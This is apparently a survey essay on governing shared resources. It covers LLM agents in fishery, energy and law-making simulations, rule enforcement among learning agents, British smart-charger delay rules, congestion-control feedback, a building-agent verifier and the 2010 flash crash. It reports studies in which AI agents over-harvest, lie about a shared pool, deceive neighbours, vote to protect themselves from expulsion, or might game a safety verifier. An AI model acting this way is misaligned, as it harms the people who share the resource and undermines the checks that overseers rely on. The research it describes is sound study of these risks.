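In another variation, Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion, and overuse rose by 22% among the four most successful models. When agents running these models could talk, they usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable level. About 54% of their utterances were negotiation, and 1% were excuses or punishments. These groups relied on agreements and made almost no use of the sanctions that Ostrom found in lasting commons.

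Piatti and colleagues also gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into a pattern before adding a fifth that pursued only its own profit and knew nothing about the earlier months. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the catch was divided much less equally. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it. Such newcomers would arrive regularly in an open environment.

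### Hundreds of agents

Five agents can hold a discussion, but a busy online service may have hundreds of anonymous users with no way to talk to one another. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied that situation with groups of 4 to 256 agents in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Consulting a language model for every move of every agent would be expensive, so they asked each model to describe a strategy once and then turn it into a program. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each produced 512 selfish and 512 public-spirited strategies for each of three games.

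In the shared-stock game, each agent takes either a modest share or twice as much, and sees only how many agents took the modest share in the previous round. A full stock recovers completely if every agent takes the modest share, but is permanently depleted after one round if they all take double.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 people who each use such an agent and tend to copy the model and attitude of people whose agents earn more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone did poorly. The game's growth rule may explain this. In a group of four, a single greedy agent reduces the next round's stock by about 16%, so its behaviour soon harms it too. In a group of 64, the reduction is less than 1%. The greedy agent doubles its take in both cases. This is the c/n problem again, but here it arises through imitation and doesn't require any agent to calculate.

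A regulator or a cautious owner can read and test a strategy written as code before deploying it. But a fixed program cannot respond sensibly to a course of play that its conditions do not cover. An agent that consults its model every round might be able to, although its owner could not inspect its decisions in advance.

### When one agent has more power

GovSim gives every agent the same rights, whereas a real shared resource may have one user who can take more than the rest or take last. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts an experiment that Ostrom and two colleagues ran with people. Four agents share a pool of $120 that doubles each round, up to that limit, and each may take up to $30 per round in steps of $3. Every $3 an agent takes earns it 1 point, while every $3 left in the pool earns each of the four agents 0.75 points, or 3 points in total. In the terms used earlier,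 g = 1, c = 3 and n = 4, so an agent gains by taking but reduces the group's total.

Borah compared this game among equals with three others. In the first, a "boss" moves after the other three agents and sees what they took, but may take no more than $30. In the second, a "king" also moves last and may take everything that is left. In the third, the king also tells the others how much the pool contains and can lie about it. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, for six of the eleven models in the study.

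| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 90 | 47 | 23 | 13 |

Each figure comes from only five runs, so a 20-point difference is a single run. Even so, the overall pattern is clear. Most of these models sustained the pool when the agents were equals, but often ruined it when one agent had more power. The boss and the king differ only in their role names and the $30 cap. GPT-5 succeeded in all five runs with the cap and failed in all five without it, which is a good argument for a hard quota on the most powerful user.

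The results among equals are better in Borah's experiment than in GovSim. GPT-4o, for example, reached 100%, up from only 53% in GovSim. But the two are hard to compare because Borah's agents earn points for what they leave in the pool, so they benefit immediately from restraint.

### An energy reserve that selfish agents could have kept

Users can empty a lake without making a mistake, because their task may have been impossible or each may have had an interest in taking what it could. To account for both possibilities, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Draining the Energy Commons* what ideal planners and ideal selfish users would have done in the same situation.

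The four agents are households that produce some electricity by day and need more at night. Each has its own battery, and all four can draw on a shared reserve that refills fastest when half full. The agents cannot communicate, do not know how many rounds there will be, and have instructions to keep their own electricity service running. They also know that heavy use can reduce the reserve's future capacity.

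The four households together need 11 kWh a night from the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept this need constant and changed only how fast the reserve could refill. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 each played ten runs of 24 rounds in every condition, in groups of four copies of the same model. When the reserve could replace 11 kWh or more, all three models preserved it. When it could replace at most 9.17 kWh, 29 of the 30 groups practically emptied it. To prevent this, each household would have had to cut its nightly use of 10 kWh by roughly half a kilowatt-hour.

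A planner looking after all four households could have kept the reserve in good condition. Even four households that each cared only about themselves could have done so, as long as they gave enough weight to the future. If the calculation discounts each later round by a constant factor of 0.95, service ten rounds ahead counts 60% as much as service now, and the selfish households preserve the reserve. With a factor of 0.90, it counts 35% as much, and they drain the reserve about as badly as the language models did.

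The models therefore behaved like impatient users, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could each have produced the same pattern. More time to reason helped Gemini considerably but did not help the other two. The planner and the selfish households were also simplified, since each could follow only a fixed policy throughout.

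### Agents that make their own laws

In the experiments so far, the agents could make promises to each other but could not enforce them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents pass laws. After each harvest, the agents discuss the situation and may propose laws written as short Python programs. A checker runs each proposal on a copy of the simulation and returns faulty ones for repair. The agents see a summary of what the law would do and then vote. A law that wins a majority takes effect automatically and stays in force. Laws can limit catches, impose fines, move fish between accounts or expel a member.

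Every agent needs 7 tons a round to survive, or 35 tons for all five. An agent that gets less draws on its savings and drops out permanently when they run out. Rehm ran eight models five times in each of three conditions, with and without laws. The last two columns of the table give the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without any agent starving.

| Condition | Sustainable catch per round | Without laws | With laws |
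|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 tons | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | Falls to 32.5 tons | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 28 tons | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain of 22.5 points under abundance is encouraging but not firmly established. It would be statistically significant as a single comparison (p = 0.035), but Rehm made six, and the standard correction for this raises the p-value to 0.211. The advantage disappears under fatal scarcity.

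A catch of 28 tons can feed exactly four agents, so unless the community has reserves, one member must leave or someone will starve. Proposals to expel a named member were the second most common kind, at 17% of the total, evidently for this reason. Only 1.6% of them passed, compared with 35% of proposals to limit catches.

Rehm then held new votes on different forms of a law that one of the agents had written. Only 8% of votes were in favour when the summary showed that the law would expel a particular agent at once, compared with 55% when the expulsion would happen in a later round and the summary showed no effect. The gap remained when voters could read the full program, even though most of them correctly described the expulsion in their own words. A human who approves rules written by agents could also miss something that a preview leaves out. A better preview would run each law under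 a future shortage as well as under present conditions.

One of the study's own results weakens Rehm's conclusion that the vote is the bottleneck. When a single agent could enact laws without a vote, every proposed expulsion took effect, but only 15% of the runs succeeded. The agents must have made other mistakes too, perhaps acting too late. The runs with an expulsion in the first three rounds all succeeded, but there were only seven, and they may have been healthier from the start.

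Two other changes each raised success under fatal scarcity to 27.5%. When the agents were allowed to reason at greater length, all eleven successful groups reduced their membership. When the community was given a treasury of 100 tons, enough to cover the shortfall of 7 tons a round for 14 rounds, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. The treasury let the agents avoid deciding whether to reduce their membership, a decision they handled badly.

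### Foresight, coordination and greed

Such collapses have three common explanations. The agents may fail to foresee how their catch will affect next month's stock. They may understand the limit but fail to coordinate on who takes how much. Or they may understand the limit and be able to agree on shares, but take more out of greed. All three leave an empty lake, so researchers cannot tell them apart from the outcome alone.

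The variations by Piatti and colleagues come closest to separating poor foresight, poor coordination and greed as causes of failure, because each changed mainly one of them. The universalization hint improved foresight without changing the agents' goals, and survival rose. Removing the discussion took away a means of coordination without changing the agents' understanding, and over-use rose. Giving one agent a selfish goal lowered survival. Each of the three causes can therefore explain some failures.

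Lack of foresight was probably the most important cause of collapse for the models of 2024. When Piatti and colleagues asked single agents how much to harvest, even the best models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. A model's score on this test closely predicted how long its groups lasted (R² = 0.92). But more capable models tend to be better at everything, so the correlation does not prove that foresight was the cause. The number in the hint may also have helped the agents coordinate by giving them all the same figure to aim at.

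Greed alone cannot explain the result of the energy experiment, since greedy but patient households would have kept the reserve. The experiment does not distinguish poor foresight from poor coordination. In Rehm's experiment, the agents saw at least part of the solution and wrote it into their proposals, so a lack of foresight cannot fully explain that result. The repeated votes are especially informative because the law and the situation stayed the same and only the timing and presentation of the expulsion changed.

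Self-interest explains some of the resistance to expulsion. In seven of the eight models, agents were less likely to support their own proposal when it turned out to expel them than when it expelled someone else. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when they expelled another agent and 3% of the time when they expelled itself. But self-interest cannot explain why agents also refused to expel others when doing so would have helped them survive. That refusal looks more like a reluctance to do visible harm, which is usually welcome in an AI system. These attitudes were also unstable, since a single sentence in the prompt could raise the share of agents voting for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

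How much greed matters also depends on how fast the resource grows. In the rule-based simulations of *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), groups of altruists lasted longest when the stock grew slowly, while groups that mixed altruists with selfish agents usually did best when it grew fast. Mixed groups of language-model agents showed this advantage under fast growth less reliably, apparently because the agents stuck to their initial norms.

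Agents that lack foresight may need only a warning about the fish stock, while those that cannot coordinate need a way to agree on shares. Neither remedy will stop an agent whose principal wants it to take as much as possible.

### Boycotting an agent that nobody can reprogram

Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a way to restrain such an agent without a central authority. Their agents were reinforcement learners, not language models, and learned by trial and error to collect apples on a grid. A tree died if it lost more than five apples, so a rule limited each agent to three at a time. Four agents obeyed the rule, and a fifth took up to five at a time.

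Nobody can change the fifth agent's program or fine it. Instead, the other four learn to boycott it. A detector identifies the rule-breaker, and during training each obedient agent tries to maximise

own apples − B × average apples of the detected rule-breakers

The larger B is, the more effort an agent puts into keeping apples away from the rule-breaker, even if this leaves the agent itself somewhat worse off. When B = 0, the agent does not boycott.

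| Strength of the boycott (B) | Apples for the rule-breaker | Average apples for an obedient agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,063 | 976 |
| 0.5 | 1,014 | 964 |
| 1 | 892 | 950 |
| 2 | 818 | 910 |

If the fifth agent also obeyed, each of the five would collect about 985 apples. The fifth agent therefore collects more by breaking the rule at B = 0 and B = 0.5, but no longer does at B = 1, where each obedient agent loses about 3% of its apples because of the boycott. In a second experiment, where the rule-breaker could collect apples faster than the others, B had to reach 1.5 before obeying yielded more apples than breaking the rule.

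Taking part in the boycott leaves obedient agents worse off, so an owner could benefit by leaving it to others. Sun and colleagues recognise that a stronger boycott might leave fewer agents willing to comply. They also assume that at least 80% of agents obey from the start, which is a strong assumption for an open environment.

A third experiment gives some idea of what happens when cheating spreads. Eight of ten agents always obeyed, and the other two could choose whether to obey. Under a boycott with B = 2, a lone rule-breaker collected 481 apples instead of the 728 it would have collected by obeying. When both broke the rule, they collected 678 each. Either would then have gained only 5 apples by switching back to obeying, so the boycott was almost no deterrent.

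In the apple game, counting apples identified every violation without error. Sun and colleagues leave the effect of detection errors to future work. False accusations and name changes would weaken a boycott as they weaken a fine. Many useful rules are also vaguer than a limit of three apples. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) adapts GovSim so that agents can file reports, and takes its norms from the United Nations' code of conduct for responsible fisheries. These norms include honest reporting of catches and respect for shared resources, and a simple count cannot establish whether an agent has complied with them.

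### From the lake to deployed agents

In nearly all the experiments, every agent in a group is a copy of the same language model. Copies may easily agree on an equal split, but they are also likely to make the same mistake in the same month. A real service would have different models working for principals with different aims. The experiment with a greedy newcomer is a small step toward that mixture. *Social Priors* (2026) goes slightly further by replacing one of GovSim's five agents with a model trained to be either prosocial or antisocial, though the other four are still identical.

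The agents in GovSim also receive a correct description of how the stock grows. Deployed agents often lack this information, and any they have may be wrong. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) falsely told agents in a game of industry and war that a shared resource could regenerate. Depletion was lower when the agents could see how much of the resource was left and how far their neighbours had kept their word. Some agents deceived their neighbours even without permission to lie. Publishing an accurate reading of the stock is therefore a simple measure worth trying, but agents' statements about their plans need checking.

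Small changes of wording can matter as much as the rules. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added sentences to GovSim's prompts describing how the agents regarded, trusted or influenced one another. In groups of three, friendly relations produced clearly better results than hostile ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. But compared with prompts that didn't mention relations, the friendly sentences improved results for some models and worsened them for others. Even stating that relations were neutral changed the outcome. An operator therefore cannot assume that a model that showed restraint in one published test will do so under a different prompt.

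Group size is another limitation. The experiments with discussion or voting had three to five agents, and the one with hundreds allowed neither. These results don't show whether a few hundred agents could negotiate a limit, or whether the debate would use up time and computing power that they have to share. Several of the 2026 studies also used smaller models, partly to save money, so the strongest current models may do better.

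Most of the games have a fixed length, and an agent that knows when the end is coming has no reason to leave anything behind. In two of Borah's surviving runs, the king took very little until the last round, when it took a large share. An open-ended service has no last round, which should make restraint more attractive. Hiding the end of a game is evidently not enough to produce restraint, though, since the agents in the energy experiment did not know how long their game would last and still started to run down the reserve within the first few rounds. Even in an open-ended service, an individual agent may have a short horizon if its principal needs it for only one task.

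The kind of resource also matters. Overfishing causes lasting damage because a smaller stock produces fewer young fish. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim to show what could happen to shared API credits, reservoirs and transmission lines, but these recover differently. Rain refills a reservoir however little water is left, and a daily allowance of API credits resets each day. A power line's capacity is available again as soon as demand falls, so agents that share one need to avoid drawing on it at the same time.

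## Car chargers on the electricity grid: random delays and broadcast signals

A home car charger can be a simple autonomous agent. Its owner plugs in the car in the evening, and the charger picks the cheapest hours to draw power while still filling the battery by morning. One charger's choice makes no difference to the grid, but thousands of chargers that receive the same prices will pick the same hours. Together they may overload a power line that could serve them all if their charging were spread over the night.

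### Why chargers start together

The simplest cause is a shared clock. If a popular tariff becomes cheap at half past midnight, every charger waiting for it starts then. The charger maker Pod mentions other times when chargers could act together, such as when the cheap period ends or when power returns after an outage.

Prices that vary through the night may not solve the problem. Suppose 10,000 cars each need two hours of charging, on a night when electricity costs 10p per unit between 2 and 4 a.m. and 11p at all other times. Every charger picks the same two hours, even though the saving is only a penny per unit. If the supplier raises the price of those hours to 12p the next night, the chargers all avoid them and may well crowd into another two hours. A shared price raises the correlation between the chargers' demands, which makes the peaks in total demand so large.

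A typical home charger draws about 7 kW, so 10,000 of them starting together add 70 MW of demand. Because the grid itself stores very little electricity, power stations and batteries have to supply the extra power within seconds.

### The rules in Great Britain

*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* apply to new chargers for homes and workplaces. Most of the duties took effect on 30 June 2022, according to the official guidance (2022), and they fall on the charger's seller, not its owner.

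The Regulations require a charger to come with default charging hours outside the peak, which they define as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays. The owner can accept, change or remove these hours on first use, and can change them again at any later time. Chargers sold with a demand-side response agreement, under which they adjust their demand on request, do not need the default hours.

Moving demand out of the peak can itself create a common starting time. If several manufacturers set their default hours to begin at 10 p.m., every car plugged in earlier that evening will be waiting for the same moment. The Regulations therefore also require a random delay:

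- Whenever the charger is about to start, or to raise or lower its power, it waits for a random time of up to 600 seconds, chosen afresh on each occasion to the nearest second.
- The charger must also be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and it must be possible to change the maximum remotely.
- The owner can cancel the delay on any occasion, unless doing so would endanger someone's health or safety.
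- The delay does not apply if something else has already imposed an equivalent one, or if the charger is providing a demand-response service that needs it to react directly.

The table shows how the load from 10,000 chargers of 7 kW each would build up after a common start time, assuming the delays spread their starts evenly.

| Time after the common start | No delay | Up to 600 seconds | Up to 1,800 seconds |
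|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 70 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| 1 minute | 70 MW | 7 MW | 2.3 MW |
| 5 minutes | 70 MW | 35 MW | 11.7 MW |
| 10 minutes | 70 MW | 70 MW | 23.3 MW |
| 30 minutes | 70 MW | 70 MW | 70 MW |

With the standard delay, about 17 chargers start each second and the load grows by about 117 kW per second. Because the delays are random, the number starting in a given second varies, but with this many chargers the variation is small, typically about four chargers (29 kW) either way. The chargers do not need to communicate, and nobody needs to know how many there are.

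### What the delay leaves unsolved

The delay gives the grid time to adjust, but the load still reaches 70 MW after ten minutes. A local network that could carry only 50 MW would overload after about seven minutes instead of immediately.

The peak itself falls only if some cars finish before others start. If each of the 10,000 cars needs two hours and the cheap period lasts six, charging them in three equal shifts would cut the peak to about 23 MW. Random starting times spread over the first four hours would cut it to about 35 MW. A delay of ten or even thirty minutes is too short to lower the peak, because nearly all the cars are still charging when the last one starts.

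Owners can cancel the delay, but they have little reason to. The average wait is five minutes, in which a 7 kW charger would have supplied about 0.6 kWh. If cheap electricity costs 20p less per kWh than ordinary electricity, the owner loses at most about 12p, and nothing if the car can still finish within the cheap period. The rule also still works if some owners cancel. If a tenth of them opted out, 7 MW of demand would arrive at once and the other 63 MW would still build up over ten minutes. With most shared resources, users gain much more by ignoring the rules, so letting them opt out might not work elsewhere.

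The exception for demand response is more worrying, although it makes sense because a service that has to steady the grid within seconds cannot wait ten minutes. A company controlling 50,000 chargers could switch 350 MW on or off with one command, and a software fault or an intruder could do the same. Random delays help when many chargers are set to switch at the same time, but they do little about the risk of one company controlling them all. The government has proposed licences for companies that control appliances remotely, in a separate part of its *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme*.

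### Compliance so far and the planned replacement

Because the Regulations apply to the product, the state does not have to monitor millions of owners. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces them against sellers, who must supply a statement of compliance with each charger and keep technical documents showing how it meets the rules.

The UK government's *Smart charging process evaluation findings report* found that over 90% of the charger models on the market in the first quarter of 2023 had the required non-security features, according to the companies' own reports. But agreements with the regulator allowed some sellers to legally sell non-compliant chargers temporarily. The evaluators described the use of default hours and random delays as "immature" and concluded that the expected effects had not fully appeared.

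These findings cover compliance and use, not how much synchronised demand the delay has prevented. Measuring that would require second-by-second load readings around a common starting time, preferably from similar neighbourhoods with and without compliant chargers. A share of models is also a poor guide to a share of installed chargers, because one popular model may account for many installations and older chargers are still installed.

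*Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), a government consultation published in December 2025, set out plans to replace the 2021 Regulations. The draft *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* would keep the delays of 10 and 30 minutes, but if an owner cancels the delay, it would return the next time the charger is used. The draft would also extend the delay to home batteries and many kinds of electric heating from 31 December 2027. The government planned to put the final version to Parliament in the first half of 2026 and expected the minor changes for chargers to take effect in the last quarter of that year.

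The extension matters because a random delay affects only the devices that have it. Heat pumps and batteries follow the same tariffs as cars, so demand could still jump suddenly in a neighbourhood where every charger complies.

### One signal for everyone

A network operator that wants to limit the total load needs more than random delays. It can measure the total and broadcast one signal to all chargers. This is simpler than assigning each charger a quota, which would require the operator to know which chargers are connected and what each one needs.

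The internet has long used a method of this kind, called additive increase and multiplicative decrease, to share the capacity of its links. Each user raises its rate by a fixed amount at every step until the link becomes congested, then cuts it by a fixed proportion, often half. Internet users usually detect congestion from a lost packet of data. Chargers with adjustable power could instead receive a message that the local transformer has reached its limit.

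Two users who share a capacity of 10 might start with unequal rates of 8 and 2. Congestion makes them halve their rates to 4 and 1, which frees 5 units. Their rates then grow at the same speed, each gaining 2.5, until the total is 10 again.

| Congestion signals so far | User A at full capacity | User B at full capacity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 5.75 | 4.25 | 1.5 |
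| 3 | 5.375 | 4.625 | 0.75 |

The gap between the two chargers' power use stays the same when both increase by the same amount, and halves each time both halve. The chargers therefore approach equal shares without exchanging messages, and the operator never learns how much either one uses.

When users halve their rates at each signal, the total swings between 5 and 10, so on average a quarter of the capacity goes unused. If they cut their rates by only a fifth, the total stays between 8 and 10 and just a tenth goes unused, but the gap shrinks more slowly. It takes seven signals instead of two to reduce the gap from 6 to 1.5 or less.

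The method also depends on everyone backing off. If both users start at 5 and B ignores the signal, A drops to 2.5 while B stays at 5. Both then gain 1.25, so they reach capacity at 3.75 and 6.25. The next two times they reach capacity, A has 2.81 and then 2.11. A loses a quarter of its share each time, and B eventually takes almost everything. With ten users, one of whom never backs off, the other nine lose only 5% of their combined share at each signal, but that one user still ends up with almost everything.

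A home charger's wiring limits it to about 7 kW, so one owner who ignores the signal cannot take all the available power, but still charges at full speed and leaves less for the neighbours. Many such owners could overload the line, and the operator cannot identify them from the total load alone. Under the 2021 Regulations, chargers must be able to measure their power every second and send the readings over a network. An operator with access to that data could find these owners, but would also learn a good deal about when people come home.

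A user can also get a larger share by posing as several users. The method gives each connection an equal share, so if one of two users opens three connections and the other opens one, the first ends up with 7.5 of the 10 units. This is a Sybil attack used to gain capacity instead of votes. A charger with a fixed physical connection is much harder to duplicate than a data stream.

### A correct total with unpredictable shares

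Many devices can only be on or off, so they cannot halve their consumption. An operator can instead use the signal to change the probability that each device switches on. *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles* (Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens to individual users under this kind of control. The operator in the model knows only the total consumption, or an average of recent totals. The agents have private aims, respond to the signal with some randomness and do not communicate with one another.

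Fioravanti and colleagues want total use to stay within the limit and each agent's average use to settle at a level that does not depend on how the system started. They call this second property predictability, and argue that a provider needs it to write contracts, because without it the provider cannot promise a customer a particular level of service. Fairness, meaning equal averages for all agents, is a further requirement.

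Engineers commonly regulate a total with a proportional-integral controller, which reacts both to the current error and to the errors it has accumulated. In the main example, the error is the target minus the average of the last two totals, and the controller calculates

new signal = old signal + 0.1 × (new error + 4 × old error)

The controller is good at hitting its target because the old signal carries over in full, so even a small shortfall keeps pushing the signal up until the shortfall disappears.

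The example has ten agents, each on or off, and a target of five on at a time. The first five agents tend to switch on when the signal is above 5, and the other five when it is below 1. The formulas for their behaviour give these probabilities of being on:

| Signal | Each of the first five | Each of the other five | Average number on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above 5 | 97% | 3% | 5 |
| Between 1 and 5 | 2% | 3% | 0.25 |
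| Well below 1 | 2% | 98% | 5 |

The average total is five whether the signal is high or low, so the total does not move the signal from one region to the other. An agent in the first group, however, is on nearly all the time in one case and hardly ever in the other. Fioravanti and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations and found that this agent's average use depended on the controller's starting state. The controller still regulated the total well, so an auditor who examined only the total would not detect this dependence.

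They also proved a general result. No controller of this type can guarantee predictability if four conditions hold:

- Each agent chooses among a limited number of levels, such as on and off.
- The probabilities of these choices change smoothly with the signal, without jumps.
- The operator averages a limited number of past readings.
- The quantities involved are fractions of whole numbers, as they are in an ordinary digital computer.

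This happens because the controller's memory is its starting value plus a running sum of errors. With limited choices, these sums can only land on a fixed grid of values. Two controllers whose starting values lie on different grids can never reach the same state, so the system's state always depends partly on where it started.

The proof rules out a guarantee but does not show that the differences between users will be large. They are large in the example because the two groups respond to the signal in opposite ways, so the operator can reach the same total in two quite different ways. If every charger became less likely to switch on as the price rose, one price would usually produce the right total, and the starting state would probably matter much less. The example is still a fair warning, because an operator rarely knows how all its users respond. Fioravanti and colleagues note that some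 of them had used such a controller in earlier work on hybrid cars that switched to electric mode in response to a city's pollution level.

Their remedy is a controller whose memory fades. In the example, it keeps 99% of the old signal at each step instead of all of it:

new signal = 0.99 × old signal + 0.1 × (new error + 4.01 × old error)

The direct influence of the starting signal falls to 37% after 100 steps and to less than 1% after 500. Halving has the same effect in additive increase and multiplicative decrease, where each cut removes part of the initial inequality between users. For the remedy to work in general, each agent must also have at least a small chance of making every available choice, whatever the signal, and must not get stuck in a subset of its possible states.

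A fading signal leaves a lasting error in the total, because the signal decays unless a continuing shortfall replenishes it. To keep the signal at 5, for example, the average total has to stay about 0.1 below the target of five. An operator can allow for a small, known error by leaving some spare capacity, and this seems a reasonable trade for removing the influence of the starting state. Predictable shares can still be unequal, so the operator has to check fairness separately.

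### Buildings whose agents serve different people

Chargers and broadcast signals manage only electrical load. In a building, cutting electricity use may also make someone uncomfortable, and that person may not be the one who gets paid. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes rules for such cases and works through a hypothetical summer afternoon in an office building.

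The building has four agents. One acts for the electricity grid, one for the building's operator and one for the tenants, and the fourth tracks carbon emissions. At 1:20 p.m., the grid's agent offers to pay for a 120 kW cut in demand between 2 and 4 p.m., and it needs an answer within 60 seconds.

Two levels of rules apply. The ordinary rules keep the offices between 21 and 26°C, and the tenants' agent may raise the upper limit by one degree in return for compensation. The agents cannot bargain away the higher-level rules, which include an absolute limit of 28°C. Changing a higher-level rule requires notice, the consent of every group involved and approval by a human. A separate program, the verifier, checks each plan against both levels using a simplified thermal model of the building. Every command to the cooling equipment must pass through the verifier.

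The operator's agent first proposes cutting demand by 150 kW, because larger cuts earn larger payments. The model predicts 27.5°C on the top floor, with a margin of error of one degree. The temperature could therefore reach 28.5°C, so the verifier rejects the plan. The agent then proposes cooling the building in advance and cutting demand by 120 kW. The new prediction is 26.9°C, or 27.9°C at worst, and the verifier accepts the plan 47 seconds after the original request.

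This is regimentation, which Ghoroghi reserves for immediate harms that a program can check in seconds. Carbon emissions are harder to predict, and those from a single afternoon matter little, so the verifier leaves them to later audits, with penalties for repeated excesses. An agent's principal can also appeal to human auditors, who would examine the verifier's record of past errors.

Nobody has built or tested the system, and much would depend on the verifier's accuracy. In the example, the accepted plan stays within the limit by only a tenth of a degree. Ghoroghi acknowledges that real models of this kind often have larger margins of error, and with a margin of 1.2 degrees the verifier would have rejected this plan too. A wide margin blocks harmless plans, but the offices can overheat if the margin is set narrower than the model's real error. Agents might also learn where the model is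 wrong and design their plans to exploit its errors.

The verifier also protects only its own building. If the grid's agent sent the same request to a thousand offices, many might start cooling in advance at the same time, then turn their cooling back up together when the event ended at 4 p.m. Each plan could satisfy all of its building's rules and still contribute to two new surges on the grid. Ghoroghi leaves open how the design would cope with thousands of simultaneous events across a district. The design would probably need something like the chargers' random delay, or a limit on the combined load, which no single building's verifier could calculate.

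## Stock markets: automatic limits on trading programs after the 2010 flash crash

An exchange, unlike a program that checks a single building, can measure the combined effect of many agents because every order it handles passes through its computers. It can also stop trading when that effect becomes dangerous. US exchanges and regulators have added several automatic limits since 2010, and some have since been tested in crises.

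The resource that trading programs share is liquidity, the ability to buy or sell without moving the price much. It comes from other traders' standing orders. Suppose buyers are waiting to buy 100 contracts at a price of 1,120 and another 100 at each quarter-point step below it. A program that sells 250 contracts at once uses up the first two steps and half of the third, so the price falls by half a point. If the buyers first cancel nine-tenths of their orders at each price, the same sale uses up 25 steps and the price falls by 6 points.

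Each sale leaves fewer buy orders for the next seller, just as each catch leaves fewer fish. But buyers can also cancel their orders within milliseconds and place new ones just as quickly.

### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, with no news to explain it. This became known as the flash crash. Staff from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, investigated it together and published *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* that September.

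The crash began in the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The fund manager Waddell & Reed wanted to protect its share portfolio by selling 75,000 of these contracts. The timeline combines the joint report's account, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) reproduce in *The Flash Crash*, with the order data in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016).

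| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | Waddell & Reed's program starts selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 of them, worth about $1.9 billion |
| About 2:42 | The steepest fall begins, and the E-mini loses nearly 5% in three and a half minutes |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses trading |
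| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back where it was before the drop |

The program was set to sell contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule is reasonable as long as high volume means many willing buyers. That afternoon, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold very little for long. According to the joint report, they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds shortly before the pause, about half of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

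Kirilenko and colleagues found that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its earlier level. At a fixed 9% of volume, the program would sell nearly eight times as fast in such a market, even if no new buyer had arrived. It finished in about 20 minutes. According to the joint report, the same firm had once spent more than five hours on a sale of similar size, when it also considered price and time.

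Other firms' safety measures then made the crash worse. Many trading programs stop automatically when prices move so far that the data might be wrong. Each stop protected its own firm, but together the stops removed buyers from the market. For a few stocks, the only orders left were placeholders that market makers (firms that undertake to quote prices continuously) had entered at absurd prices because they never expected to trade at them. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 in four minutes.

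The pause in the E-mini worked differently from a firm's decision to withdraw. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the five seconds, but the exchange's computer executed no trades, according to the published version of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper. The exchange then held an auction to set a single reopening price. The pause gave buyers time to return without having to trade while the price was falling.

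### The dispute over causes

The joint report attributed the crash to nervous market conditions combined with the large, insensitive sell program. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, replied that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the worst three and a half minutes and made over half of its sales while prices were rising. *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* (FOW) quotes Waddell & Reed's similar defence that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily.

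Both companies had a stake in the answer. A share of total sales is also a poor measure of pressure on the price. If fast traders pass one contract around ten times, the total rises by ten sales although nobody has left the market. A fund that sells and doesn't buy back can affect the price much more than you would expect from its 5% share of sales.

Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders deepened the crash but did not cause it. These traders often take the last few contracts available at a given price just before the price changes. In a calm market, this speeds up small price movements and costs slower traders money, but in a falling market it also uses up buy orders when they are scarcest.

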